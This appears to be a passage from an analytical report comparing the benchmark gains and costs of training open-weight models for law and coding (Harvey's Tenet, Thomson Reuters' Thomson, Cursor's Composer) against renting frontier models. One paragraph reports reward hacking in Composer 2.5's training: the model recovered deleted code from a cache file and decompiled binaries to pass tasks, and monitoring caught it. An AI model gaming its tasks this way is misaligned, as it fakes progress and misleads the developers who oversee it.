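| Kimi K2.6 before training | 11 | 86.3% | $75 |
| Kimi K2.6 after SFT | 15 | 87.6% | $84 |
| GLM 5.1, open-weight | 12 | 89.2% | $121 |
| GPT-5.5 | 11 | 89.2% | $560 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14 | 91.1% | $954 |

The trained model passed one more task than Opus, a difference well within chance. If a model's true pass rate is 14%, its score on 100 tasks has a standard error of √(0.14 × 0.86 / 100), or about 3.5 points. The difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 5 points, so the trained model could be anywhere from 9 points worse than Opus to 11 points better. Both models attempted the same tasks, which probably narrows the range somewhat, but not enough to make a one-task lead meaningful.

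Even the gain of four tasks over the untrained model could be due to chance. At best, the trained model passed the same 11 tasks as the untrained model, plus four more. If training had made no difference, and each change was as likely to be a loss as a gain, all four changes would be gains one time in 16. Opus also met more of the criteria, so its typical answer was more complete.

The saving is much more convincing, since the trained model cost less than a tenth as much as Opus to run. But Kimi cost slightly less before it was trained, so Harvey and Fireworks saved money by choosing an open-weight model, not by training it. Training may have improved its quality slightly.

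The highest score in these experiments came from pairing two models without training either one. GLM 5.1 did most of the work and could ask Opus for advice, which it did an average of 0.83 times per task. The pair passed 18 tasks for $368. This score is also too close to the others to show that the pair is better. A firm using this arrangement would send parts of its clients' matters to Anthropic.

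Fireworks also tried reinforcement learning (RL) on Kimi K2.6, which raised the share of criteria met to 88.6%. Much of the rise came in a single jump two steps before the run ended, so it is hard to tell how stable the gain was. Applied Compute, another of Harvey's partners, got a larger gain from GLM 5.1. Its *Training a State-of-the-Art Legal Agent with Harvey* (2026) reports that post-training raised the share from 85.3% to 91.3%, above GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

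### Tenet

Harvey released a research preview of its own model, Tenet, in August. Harvey trained it from Kimi K3, a much stronger model than K2.6, using RL on about 1,750 practice environments. Each environment has an instruction, a set of client files and a rubric, like a LAB task. For each weight update, the model attempted eight tasks eight times each. Each pass through the training tasks took more than 10,000 attempts. Harvey rewarded the legal content, with a slight preference for shorter documents and for attempts that reached the same quality with fewer tokens.

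The scores below come from Fireworks, except for the last row and the note on the harness, which come from Harvey.

| Test | Kimi K3 | Tenet |
|---|---|---|
| LAB, tasks fully passed | 10.8% | 19.7% |
| LAB Contracts, tasks fully passed | 9.3% | 11.3% |
| APEX Agents, corporate law | 58.8% (67.5% in Harvey's harness) | 74.0% |
| Redline Bench, contract negotiation | 49.3% | 55.5% |
| PRBench, hard questions | 36.0% | 36.8% |

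Tenet came second on LAB, and its gain of nearly nine points over K3 is the strongest evidence that training helped. The held-out set has 120 tasks, so Tenet passed about 24 and K3 about 13. By the same rough calculation as before, the true gain could be between almost zero and 18 points.

Some of the gain may also come from differences in how the two models were tested. Harvey ran its own test of Tenet, with an extra tool that lets the model signal that it has finished. It took K3's score from Vals AI, an independent testing company. Vals AI has since added the finishing tool and made several other changes, and K3 now scores 12.9%.

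Tenet costs $5.92 a task, compared with $5.62 for K3, but it fully passes nearly twice as many tasks. Each fully passed task therefore costs about $30 with Tenet, compared with $52 with K3. A lawyer would still have to check every document, because most fail at least one criterion and nothing identifies the ones that meet them all.

LAB Contracts is closer to what the manufacturer needs because it covers the drafting, review and negotiation that a company's own lawyers do. Harvey describes Tenet's result on it as the best of any model. But the held-out set has only 50 tasks, so the two-point gain amounts to one task.

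The other tests show whether Tenet learned skills that apply beyond LAB. One is Mercor's APEX Agents, whose tasks Tenet hadn't seen. Tenet scored 15 points above K3's published score, but K3 gained almost nine of those points just by moving to Harvey's harness, where it could work directly with the files. Training accounts for the remaining 6.5. Mercor also helped build Tenet's training data, so APEX Agents may reward a similar style of work.

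Redline Bench is better evidence. The legal company Crosby wrote it, and Harvey ran Tenet in Crosby's harness. The model negotiates a contract over several rounds and returns marked-up Word documents, which is different from writing a memo. Tenet's six-point gain there suggests that some of what it learned carries over to other tests and tools.

Tenet barely improved on tests of legal knowledge, but it didn't forget the law it knew either. The gain on the hard PRBench questions wasn't statistically significant, and scores on LegalBench and two sets of contract questions stayed about the same. Harvey attributes the gains on LAB to more detailed answers and better citations, so Tenet seems to have learned to work more thoroughly without learning much more law, which fits what RL usually does.

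Harvey got some of its largest gains on narrower jobs, for which it trained separate models. One is reviewing up to 80 million tokens of documents before a merger. No existing combination of model and harness met more than 43.8% of the criteria. Harvey and Baseten built a harness in which a main agent divides the reading among helper agents, and with it the open-weight GLM-5.2 met 46.1% without further training. They then trained GLM-5.2 on its own most thorough attempts, which raised its score to 60.1%. The model had mainly learned to give its helpers more of the documents to read.

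A second model fills in tables of facts from as many as 10,000 documents. It scored 3.6 points higher for its answers and 12.1 points higher for its citations than the best alternatives, at about a tenth of the cost per cell. It learned to leave questions unanswered when they didn't apply to a document. A third model, trained on an invented law firm's past work, was competitive with frontier models at 90% lower cost per query. The manufacturer's reviews are more like these repetitive jobs than the full range of LAB.

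### One test, several scores

Harvey wrote LAB, chose its scoring rule and trained Tenet on tasks of the same design. The results may still be accurate, but Harvey's involvement makes outside tests valuable. Two companies run such tests, and the gap between their scores is larger than Tenet's gain from training.

In July, Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) introduced one outside version of the benchmark, with 120 private tasks from Harvey. Moonshot, which develops the Kimi models, reports on its website that K3 later scored 26.7% on this version and K2.6 scored 0% (Kimi, 2026). Both scores are far from those that Harvey and Fireworks used.

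| Model | One all-pass rate | Another all-pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 10.8% (Vals AI) | 26.7% (Artificial Analysis) |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0% (Artificial Analysis) | 11% (Fireworks) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7.1% (Harvey) | 14% (Fireworks) |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.1% (Harvey) | 11% (Fireworks) |

Fireworks drew its 100 tasks from the public part of LAB, while Harvey used held-out tasks and averaged the grades of models from different families. The difference for K3 is more striking because Vals AI and Artificial Analysis both use Harvey's private tasks.

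Artificial Analysis and Harvey use different harnesses, and under an all-pass rule a model can do well with one and badly with the other. Artificial Analysis left out Harvey's ready-made scripts for producing Word and PowerPoint files and gave models a simple tool for running code. It required the exact filename given in the instructions, while Harvey accepts a near match, so an excellent memo under the wrong name could fail. It also used a single judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, whereas Harvey averages the pass rates of two judges.

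Mistakes in the test can also affect scores. Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) explains that Harvey removed 17 criteria that no answer could satisfy. If each belonged to a different task, 17 of the 120 tasks had been impossible to pass. Vals AI also found that the judges couldn't see tracked changes in Word documents, which some criteria were about.

A rubric can also miss errors that a lawyer would consider serious. It lists what an answer must contain, so a false statement loses no points unless a criterion covers it. Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* now checks each document against the client's files and gives no credit for a task if it finds a serious fabrication. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 meets more of the criteria than GPT-6.2 Astra (96.0% against 93.8%) but scores lower (8.9% against 15.0%), because it makes 1.68 serious fabrications per task and Astra makes 0.06. The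 reward that Harvey describes for Tenet has no separate penalty for fabrications, so this version of the benchmark would be a useful test of Tenet.

OpenAI's Astra for Law 6.2, a closed legal system with its own legal search index, leads that version with 20.8%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon leads Vals AI's list of 19 November with 27.1%. Tenet isn't on that list, and its August score of 19.7% can't be compared with either figure because both companies have changed their tests. A law firm choosing a model should run all the candidates in one harness with one set of judges, preferably on its own past work.

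### How Thomson Reuters built Thomson

Thomson Reuters trained its model, Thomson, for law, tax and journalism. It started from Qwen3.5-397B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and changed it in three phases.

The first phase, which the company developed with Imperial College London, changed how the model answers politically contested questions. The researchers compared the model's internal activity on sensitive and neutral prompts and found a direction in which the two differed. They edited the weights to suppress activity in that direction, then used preference training to favour answers that followed a publicly written set of principles. The second phase was continued pre-training on 200 billion tokens. The third consisted of two rounds of preference training and two of RL. Each pair of rounds began with general work and ended with long research tasks that required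 tools.

Chen and colleagues compared Thomson with other models under the same conditions. If a test involved search or other tools, every model had the same ones.

| Area | Qwen3.5-397B | Thomson | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 73.3% | 78.4% | 78.3% |
| Tax | 81.9% | 85.1% | 86.3% |
| Journalism | 77.2% | 80.9% | 82.3% |
| General abilities | 73.5% | 76.7% | 78.7% |
| Average of 24 tests | 73.0% | 78.5% | 79.5% |

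Thomson roughly matched Opus in law and came close elsewhere, which is impressive for a model that started five points behind. But just over half the rise in its overall average came from two tests. Its score rose from 51.5% to 97.3% on political neutrality and from 53.0% to 75.3% on using long documents. Nearly all of the long-document gain had appeared by the end of the first phase, before the model saw any of the company's legal text. It's hard to see why changing a model's political answers would teach it to read long documents, so the original model's low score on that test may partly reflect how the team ran it.

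In law, the largest gain was on LAB, where Thomson scored 85.7% and Qwen 70.6%. These scores seem to be shares of criteria met, since no model fully passes close to that share of tasks. Thomson did no better than Qwen on a set of law-school exam questions, scoring 82.9%, while Opus scored 93.9%. Like Tenet, Thomson improved more at producing legal work than at answering exam questions.

In the research tests, each model searched with the same tools and wrote a report with citations, which helps separate the effect of training from the effect of good sources. On legal questions, Thomson scored 88.9%, Qwen 87.3% and Opus 90.8%, so training added 1.6 points but left Thomson 1.9 points behind Opus.

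On the separate grades, Thomson covered more of the points that experts considered necessary, with its completeness score rising from 0.82 to 0.87 in law and from 0.63 to 0.75 in tax. But its citations supported its claims no better than Qwen's did, scoring 0.83 in law against Qwen's 0.85, and 0.80 in tax against 0.83. Chen and colleagues emphasise that this score has improved greatly since the end of the first phase, but that phase had lowered it. A lawyer has more to read and check in a longer report whose citations are equally reliable.

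### Thomson with its own library

Thomson Reuters also compared complete systems. Thomson could search the company's legal databases and Reuters news, while models from OpenAI and Anthropic could search the web. 35 attorney editors wrote 3,035 requests like those in their daily work and compared two answers to each, without knowing which system had written them. Hiding the names reduces bias, but the editors may still prefer the company's house style, since their job title suggests that many work for Thomson Reuters.

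| Opponent, with web search | Legal requests: preferred Thomson / opponent | General requests: preferred Thomson / opponent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57% / 33% | 47% / 34% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 64% / 28% | 43% / 40% |
| GPT-5.5 | 63% / 29% | 59% / 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63% / 26% | 46% / 37% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54% / 30% | 50% / 31% |

The editors clearly preferred Thomson for legal work. They rated its answers five to ten points higher for completeness and six to nine points higher for usefulness. But they rated legal soundness about equally, with Thomson scoring between 1.2 points lower and 2.4 points higher. The research tests also found that Thomson's answers covered more but weren't noticeably more correct.

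This comparison can't show how much of the preference came from training, because Thomson had a library its rivals lacked. Chen and colleagues removed parts of their system to look into this. On legal requests, editors preferred the full system to a version with only news search by 57% to 24%, which suggests the legal databases matter a lot. Yet editors were almost evenly split, 41% to 40%, between the full system and the model on its own.

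If the databases were the main advantage, the full system should have easily beaten the model on its own. One possible explanation is that a model with only a news search relies on news articles when it would do better to answer from what it has learned. The study doesn't settle this, since nobody gave the same library to an untrained Qwen or to Opus. In the research tests, where the models had the same tools, Opus did slightly better than Thomson. A publisher willing to send the passages to a lab might therefore have pleased these editors just as much by connecting its databases to a frontier model.

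Vals AI independently tested Thomson, which scored 73.4% on a legal research test, 44.0% on a tax test and 39.0% on a finance test. When Thomson wrote three answers and combined them into a fourth, its scores rose to 78.6%, 52.8% and 42.1%. Thomson Reuters doesn't give the original Qwen's scores on these tests, so we can't tell from them how much Thomson gained from training.

The company did try combining Qwen's answers this way on four other groups of tests. It raised Qwen's average from 65.1% to 71.2%, while Thomson scored 71.9% with a single answer. Chen and colleagues count this in favour of training, since an untrained model has to do four times the work for every question. That matters for a company with millions of questions, but one with a few hundred difficult ones could get most of the improvement without training anything.

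Thomson Reuters has published the weights of the smaller version of Thomson, so outsiders can examine at least that version. It has 35 billion parameters, and training raised its average score from 71.7% to 74.6%.

### Training Composer inside Cursor

Software suits RL better than law does, because programs can check more of the work. But programmers care about more than passing tests, including whether the code is readable, how long the model takes and whether it makes changes nobody asked for.

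Cursor trained its coding model, Composer 2, in a copy of its product, starting from Kimi K2.5. For each practice task, Cursor started a separate virtual computer with a codebase on it, where the model could read and edit files, run commands and search the code. Cursor made a few tools stricter than in the real product so that the model would learn to use them precisely.

Some coding tasks are too long to fit in the model's context window, so Composer writes a summary partway through and continues from that. During RL, the score for the finished task also applies to the summaries, so the model learns to keep the details it will need later. Ordinary coding questions wouldn't train this skill.

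Cursor also taught the model to finish easy jobs quickly without giving up on hard ones. It subtracted a penalty from the reward:

penalty = ((1 + kx)^(1 − q) − 1) / (k(1 − q))

Here x combines the length of the attempt with the number of tool calls and turns, while k and q set the shape of the curve. If k is 1 and q is 0.5, the model loses 2 points for the first three units of effort, but also only 2 for going from eight units to 15. The model therefore loses a lot for wasted effort on a simple request and very little for slightly more effort on a long task.

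Cursor tests its models on CursorBench, which it built from its own engineers' work. In one task, an engineer complains that a program reports failure after three attempts even though the second and third succeeded. The model has to compare the code with the program's logs, ignore unrelated warnings, and trace the fault to a tool that had converted the code incorrectly. The requests are shorter and vaguer than those in public tests, and the typical solution changes 181 lines, compared with seven to ten in public tests.

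| Test | Kimi K2.5 in Cursor's harness | Kimi K2.5, developer's own score | Composer 2 | GPT-5.4 in Cursor's harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0% | – | 61.3% | 63.9% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1% | 73.0% | 73.7% | 76.8% |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3% | 50.8% | 61.7% | 66.5% |

Composer 2 gained 25 points on CursorBench and came close to GPT-5.4. Its gain on Terminal-Bench is also large, whichever score for Kimi one uses. But on SWE-bench Multilingual, where models fix bugs in public software, Composer scored less than a point above the score Kimi's developer reported. Much of Composer's apparent gain there comes from Kimi's lower score in Cursor's harness.

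The harness affects the rivals' scores as well. On Terminal-Bench, OpenAI reports 75.1% for GPT-5.4, nearly nine points more than Cursor measured. OpenAI's safety filters blocked five tasks in Cursor's run, and Cursor counted these as failures. Outsiders can rerun the two public tests but not CursorBench, which is private, so they can't check Cursor's best result. Cursor's customers might reasonably care more about CursorBench than about the public tests, since it resembles their own work. An independent ranking that included it would be stronger evidence than Cursor's own table.

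Composer 2.5, also built on Kimi K2.5, followed in May. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a new way to correct a single mistake in a long attempt. If the model tries to use a tool that doesn't exist but still finishes the job, the final score will hardly reflect the mistake. Cursor therefore adds a hint at that point, such as a list of the available tools, and looks at how the hint changes the model's next words. It then trains the model to respond the same way without the hint. This is on-policy distillation with the model as its own teacher, applied only where something went wrong. A law firm could correct one bad comment in an otherwise good review the same way.

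The new model also trained on 25 times as many artificial tasks. To make one, an AI agent removes a feature from working software, and the model has to rewrite the feature so that the software's tests pass. The model sometimes cheated. Once, it recovered the deleted design from a leftover cache file, and another time it took compiled code apart to see how the original had worked. Cursor caught the cheating with monitoring tools, but a smaller company could easily have mistaken it for progress.

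### Cursor after the SpaceX purchase

Cursor no longer resembles an ordinary company adapting an open model. It began a partnership with SpaceX's AI business in April, and on 14 August it announced that SpaceX had bought it (Cursor, 2026). *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor* (Moon, 2026) gives the price as $60 billion. A few days before the purchase, *Cursor Brand Name May Not Survive SpaceX Acquisition* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported that employees had learned the Cursor name would probably disappear.

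When Cursor released Composer 2.5, it was already training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceX's computers. eWeek's *Elon Musk’s SpaceX to Acquire AI Startup Cursor for $60B* reports that attendees at a company event described this next model, Composer 3, as having no Kimi in it. Channel Insider's *SpaceX Completes $60 Billion Acquisition of AI Coding Startup Cursor* adds that the two companies had worked together on Grok 4.5 and 4.6. Composer 2 and 2.5 are still good evidence of what training an open model can achieve, but Cursor wanted to go beyond its open base as soon as it had the computing power to do so, which very few companies will ever have.

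### What the three projects have in common

All three companies started from very large models that could already do much of the job. They trained them to work more carefully and use particular tools, rather than teaching them law or programming from the beginning. The choice of base model can matter more than the training. On Artificial Analysis' first version of LAB, replacing K2.6 with K3 raised the score by nearly 27 points, about three times the gain Harvey reports from training Tenet.

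They also relied on experts to decide what counted as good work, even though software did most of the grading. Harvey used lawyers' rubrics. At Thomson Reuters, specialists wrote more than 11,000 test items, and a senior reviewer checked each one. Cursor took its test tasks from its engineers' own sessions and combined automated checks with rewards for style and communication. Another company couldn't get these kinds of rubrics and test tasks by buying computing time, though the manufacturer's lawyers could produce a small number for contracts.

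Finally, each company trained its model in a setting close to the one where people would use it. This makes the gains more useful, but it can also overstate the benefit of training, because an untrained model may only need a better set-up to do as well. The results below allow a rough check of this.

| Base model and test | Untrained | Untrained, with a better set-up | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
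| Kimi K3, corporate law tasks | 58.8% | 67.5% | 74.0% |
| GLM-5.2, document review before mergers | 43.8% at most | 46.1% | 60.1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, four groups of tests | 65.1% | 71.2% | 71.9% |
| Kimi K2.5, Terminal-Bench | 47.3% | 50.8% | 61.7% |
| Kimi K2.5, SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1% | 73.0% | 73.7% |

The better set-up was a different harness in four cases and a combination of several answers for Qwen. Trained models can sometimes benefit from a better set-up too. Thomson, for example, reached 73.9% when it combined its answers. The trained models beat the best untrained result by between less than a point and 14 points. The lead is largest where the model had to learn a way of working, such as dividing a large set of documents among helpers, and smallest where the untrained model mainly needed better tools or a few more attempts. The manufacturer should therefore spend some time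 improving the harness around an untrained open model, and measure what is still missing, before paying to train one.

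## What each option costs

A company that rents a model pays for each request and almost nothing up front. Training its own model means paying for experts' labels, staff and computing power before it has anything to use. The company then pays to run the model for users, and pays again each time it moves to a new base model. Renting can still become expensive. The Logic reports that companies such as Uber are quickly using up their AI budgets.

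### What Thomson Reuters and Harvey spent

The final training run for Thomson took three weeks, and Chen and colleagues estimate that its computing cost less than $450,000. That is about 1% of the roughly $40 million spent on the whole project over two years. The rest went on staff, experiments, experts' pay and outside firms. Chen and colleagues attribute most of it to research and infrastructure the company can reuse.

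Another company might pay more for the same run. Thomson Reuters had at most 368 Nvidia B200 chips. If it used all of them for three weeks, it paid about $2.40 per chip-hour. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (Peng, Lin and Lee, 2026) puts the market rate in June and July at $3.70 to $5.90. So Thomson Reuters either used fewer chips for this run or got a better price than a new customer would.

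Staff probably cost far more than the final run. If each of the roughly 30 people on the core effort cost $300,000 a year, two years of their time would come to $18 million, nearly half the total.

Experts' time is also expensive. *How we built Thomson* (Kardos-Nyheim, 2026) describes partner-level lawyers working full-time for months on rubrics for the hardest research questions. Lawyers also spent thousands of hours choosing between the model's answers. At $300 an hour, 5,000 hours would cost $1.5 million, more than three times as much as the final run. The company then had to check that its experts agreed. Kardos-Nyheim cites a legal test in which three experts marked the same answers out of ten and differed by nearly two points on average. He concludes that computing does not limit such a project.

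Harvey hasn't published the cost of training Tenet, but its technical details allow a rough estimate. About 150 Nvidia B300 chips running continuously for 60 days would use about 216,000 chip-hours. Thunder Compute, which rents out graphics chips, compared five providers' public prices in October 2026 and found rates from $7.10 to $17.80 per chip-hour. At those rates, Harvey's computing would have cost between $1.5 million and $3.8 million.

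The true figure may be lower, since the chips may not have run the whole time and Harvey may have negotiated a discount. But a company can't count on finding that many chips when it wants them. *The Great GPU Shortage*, published in April by the research firm SemiAnalysis, compared trying to rent a cluster to trying to buy drugs.

Harvey also paid for expert data. If an expert had spent one eight-hour day on each of its 1,750 practice environments, at $150 an hour, the work would have cost $2.1 million, about as much as the computing at a mid-range price. Harvey may have spent less, because it used some synthetic material.

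Most companies could start with something much smaller. In an example from Amazon, tuning a model to sort airline customers' requests cost $2.18 in computing. Amazon's Nova Forge, which allows deeper customisation of a closed model, costs $100,000 a year, according to a CNBC report cited by Lorica.

The manufacturer already has its lawyer's 2,000 clause decisions. If a second lawyer took three minutes to check each one, at $150 an hour, the checking would cost $15,000. Two months of an engineer's time might cost another $40,000. That brings the total to $55,000, and the computing for a small LoRA run would add little to it.

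### Serving the model and training it again

Once the model is ready, the company can pay an outside host per token or run the model on its own chips. A host can share its chips among many customers, while a company with its own chips pays for them even when they are idle. Peng and colleagues needed at least four B200 chips to run GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model, even after compressing it to 4 bits. At $4 per chip-hour, four chips cost about $140,000 a year.

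A small model is much cheaper to serve. Glenn (2026), in *Large Databases Need Small, Open-Weight Language Models*, prices a consumer graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory at up to $0.18 an hour, or about $1,600 a year.

The company must also budget for new base models. Kardos-Nyheim writes that Thomson Reuters has changed Thomson's base model many times and will continue to do so. With each change, the company has to pay for another training run, more tests and the engineers' time, but it doesn't have to repeat all the earlier work. The current version took three months from the first experiments with its base model, and Chen and colleagues expect later versions to take less time.

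The amount each version must recover therefore depends heavily on how many versions share the original investment. If Thomson Reuters spread its $40 million over five versions of the model, each would have to recover $8 million plus the cost of its own training, whereas a single version would have to recover the full $40 million.

### Token prices and cached input

Claude Fable 5.1 costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*. Peng and colleagues list Claude Opus 4.8 at $5 for input and $25 for output, and GLM-5.2 at $1.40 and $4.40. They chose GLM-5.2 because it was the highest-ranked open-weight model in early July.

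A company that uses agents may pay less than these prices for much of its input. An agent sends the model its instructions and the whole conversation so far at every step. With prompt caching, the provider can save its calculations for text it has already processed and charge less when that text is sent again. Opus 4.8 costs $0.50 per million cached tokens, a tenth of its normal input price. In September, Anthropic cut the price of cached input for Fable 5.1 by 75%. If that price was also a tenth of the normal input price before the cut, it is now $0.25 per million tokens.

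Suppose an agent reads a million tokens during a job, 95% of them from the cache, and writes 10,000. With Opus 4.8, the job would cost about $1.04, including the $6.25 per million tokens that Anthropic charges to store new text in the cache. Without caching, it would cost $5.25. GLM-5.2, an open model, would cost $1.44 from a host that gave no discount for cached text, which is more than Opus 4.8 with caching. A company therefore needs each host's cached price to compare bills.

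### How many tasks it takes to break even

A company that trains a model to save money has to use it often enough to recover the fixed cost:

tasks to break even = fixed cost / (rented price per task − own running cost per task)

In Harvey and Fireworks' trial, Claude Opus 4.7 cost $9.54 per legal task and a trained Kimi K2.6 model cost $0.84, and the two fully passed about the same number of tasks. At a saving of $8.70 per task, a $1 million training programme would break even after about 115,000 tasks, and a $40 million one after about 4.6 million. These programme costs are illustrative, since Harvey and Fireworks didn't publish what they spent on training.

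Kimi K2.6 cost only $0.75 per task before it was trained, so even a saving this large doesn't show that training is worth the money. The improvement in the model's work has to justify the expense of training.

Three changes to the example show how fragile the saving is.

| Case | Saving per task | Tasks to recover $1 million | Tasks to recover $40 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks' prices | $8.70 | 115,000 | 4.6 million |
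| The rented price halves | $3.93 | 254,000 | 10.2 million |
| The company's own chips are busy a fifth of the time | $5.34 | 187,000 | 7.5 million |
| Five more answers in every 100 need a $50 correction | $6.20 | 161,000 | 6.5 million |
| All three | −$1.93 | Never | Never |

Fireworks based the $0.84 on the rates it charges customers who share its chips. The table's third case assumes that a company with its own chips could match that cost only by keeping them busy all the time. If they were busy a fifth of the time, each task would cost five times as much, or $4.20. If they were busy less than about 9% of the time, Opus would be cheaper.

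A correction costs $50 if a lawyer who earns $150 an hour spends 20 minutes on it. If the company's own model needed five fewer corrections per 100 tasks than the rented one, the saving would rise to $11.20 per task, and the $1 million programme would break even after about 89,000 tasks.

Harvey's tasks are also unusually expensive because an agent may take hundreds of steps to finish one. The manufacturer's contract checks are much simpler. Suppose each check uses a 10,000-token contract, 10,000 cached tokens of instructions and standard terms, and a 2,000-token answer. With Opus 4.8, each check would cost about 10 cents, or $2,100 a year for 20,000 contracts. Even if running its own model were free, the manufacturer would take 26 years to recover the $55,000 it spent on training, so it would need a better reason to train one than saving on the lab's fees.

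### Owning the machines

*A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (Pan, Chodnekar and colleagues, 2025) compares nine open-weight models with closed ones at 2025 prices. It calculates that a company would take between 0.3 and 69.3 months to recover the price of its own hardware.

| Open model and hardware | Against Claude 4 Opus | Against GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| EXAONE 4.0 32B, one $2,000 card | 0.3 months | 2.3 months |
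| gpt-oss-120B, $30,000 of chips | 3.9 months | 30.9 months |
| Kimi K2, $240,000 of chips | 8.7 months | 69.3 months |

The time to break even depends as much on which commercial model a company would otherwise pay for as on which hardware it buys, because Claude 4 Opus cost about eight times as much as GPT-5 for the mix of tokens that Pan and colleagues assumed. Their figures are much too favourable to buying, because they count only hardware and electricity and assume that the machines run at full capacity throughout the working day. If a company used the machines half as much, it would take at least twice as long to break even.

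Pan and colleagues also leave out the cost of staff. By their formula, the $240,000 cluster replaces a GPT-5 bill of about $3,600 a month. Peng and colleagues put the cost of one operations engineer in Taiwan at $3,125 a month, which would use up nearly all of that saving. Pan and colleagues also assume that two-thirds of the tokens are output, which costs more than input. In Peng and colleagues' records of a coding agent using Claude, output made up about 0.1% of tokens, and most of the input came from the cache.

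Those records come from a study at Pegatron, a Taiwanese electronics manufacturer. One developer worked on the same software for two 28-day periods, using Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 through Anthropic's API in the first and the open models GLM-5.1 and 5.2 on the company's own machines in the second. Neither open model had extra training. Peng and colleagues valued the local chips at rental prices, once as if other staff shared them and once as if the developer had them to himself.

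| Cost over 28 days | Claude | Local, shared chips | Local, reserved chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model or chips | $8,785 | $2,560 | $10,752 |
| Power, support and premises | – | $893 | $893 |
| Developer's time on repairs | $989 | $2,406 | $2,406 |
| Total | $9,774 | $5,859 | $14,051 |

The local models cost 40% less than Claude on shared chips but 44% more on reserved chips. The 40% saving assumes that the developer pays for only 160 hours, although his agents sometimes ran through the night. Peng and colleagues calculate that the saving disappears if he pays for more than about 405 of the 672 hours.

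Without caching, Claude's bill would have been about $77,000. Caching also made Claude cheaper per token than the shared local chips, at $0.57 per million tokens against $2.83. Claude's total bill was higher because its agent processed 17 times as many tokens to produce a similar amount of code, so the price per token is a poor guide to the cost of a finished job.

The local models also made more work for the developer. Repairs made up 75% of the changes he saved to the codebase, compared with 46% when he used Claude. Peng and colleagues assumed that each repair took 15 minutes, which meant the local models required 40.5 more hours of repairs. They valued his time at $35 an hour, but the extra repairs would outweigh the saving from shared chips for a developer who cost more than about $132 an hour, as many senior engineers at American companies do.

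This case study covers one person, who was also one of the researchers and knew what they were testing. The model, the coding software and the work all changed between periods, so the extra repairs can't be attributed to GLM alone. The cost records are more reliable than the quality comparison, and they show that which option is cheaper can depend on whether the chips are shared.

Peng and colleagues also used their records to simulate dividing the work between the two models. Sending the largest changes to Claude and everything else to the local model saved 26% compared with using Claude for everything, while using only the local model saved 35%. The mixed arrangement needed fewer repairs than the local model alone but more than Claude alone. A company that uses both models can therefore choose how much quality to give up for a lower bill.

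For simple, repetitive work, a small open model can be far cheaper than a closed one. Glenn tested models that answer questions about each row of a database, such as whether a film review is positive. The whole set of tests cost $0.58 with a small Gemma model on one consumer graphics card, compared with an average of $226.64 for systems using Google's closed Gemini 2.5 Flash. The Gemma model matched or beat the closed alternatives 57% of the time, although small open models did worse with images and audio.

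Some of that saving came from better software, which would also cut a closed model's bill. Glenn's system removes duplicate rows before calling the model and skips rows that an earlier filter has ruled out. His figure also covers only the hours the card was working and leaves out the cost of the staff who set it up.

### When people cost more than the model

Sturm, Pichlmeier and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of RAG and Fine-Tuning for Industrial Question-Answering-Applications*, counted the time of the people who check a model's answers. They tested retrieval and fine-tuning at BMW, on questions about car manuals and reports of vehicle faults. They assumed that a person checks every answer, asks the model again after some of the failures, and otherwise finds the answer by hand. The expected cost of a correct answer is then:

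cost = (G + V + H(1 − R)(1 − S)) / (1 − R(1 − S))

G is the cost of generating an answer, V the cost of checking it and H the cost of doing the work by hand. S is the share of correct answers, and R is the chance that the person tries again after a wrong one. Sturm and colleagues set V at $0.10 and H at $1.

Suppose generating an answer costs one cent and the person tries again half the time. If the model is right 50% of the time, a correct answer costs 48 cents. Raising accuracy to 80% lowers that to 23 cents, a saving of 25 cents. A free model that is right 50% of the time would save only about one cent.

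At BMW, retrieval cost the most per request because it adds long passages to the prompt. It still had the lowest total cost because its answers needed less human work. With retrieval, the open-weight Llama 3.3 did about as well as GPT-4o on the manuals. On the fault reports, an unadapted model cost $1.43 per correct answer, more than the $1 the work would have cost by hand, because people spent so much time checking wrong answers.

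The study gives good reason to try retrieval before fine-tuning, but only when a company's documents already contain the answers, as BMW's did. The models it tested are also old now, and GPT-4o both wrote the questions and graded the answers.

The manufacturer can use the same reasoning to decide whether its $55,000 project is worthwhile. Bridgewater's trained model was 6.5 percentage points more accurate than the best frontier model. The same gain on the manufacturer's 20,000 contracts would prevent 1,300 mistakes a year. If each mistake costs $50 to correct, the company would save $65,000 a year and recover the project's cost in about ten months. Recovering it from savings on the lab's bill alone would take decades.

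That calculation holds only if the model is cheap to run. Reserving four B200 chips for the contract checker would cost more than twice what the lawyers' time is worth. The manufacturer would instead have to pay a host for each request or train a model small enough to run on cheap hardware. A small model might not improve as much from training as Bridgewater's large one did.

### Why falling prices help both sides

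The cost of reaching a given level of performance has been falling quickly. Epoch AI, a research organisation, earlier found that the price fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, published in September 2026, it estimated an average fall of about 13-fold a year. Some prices fell much faster. The cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science dropped 750-fold in less than 18 months, from about 30 cents per question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents.

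A company that rents a model can save money by switching to a cheaper one that does the same job. A company that owns its model may also be able to switch to a newer, smaller base model that matches the old one and costs less to run, but it has to train the new model first.

But cheaper rented models make it harder to recover the cost of training. If the rented price in the Harvey example fell steadily at 13-fold a year while the trained model still cost $0.84 per task, the rented model would become the cheaper one after about 11 months. To recover $1 million before then, the company would have to handle about 385,000 tasks a year.

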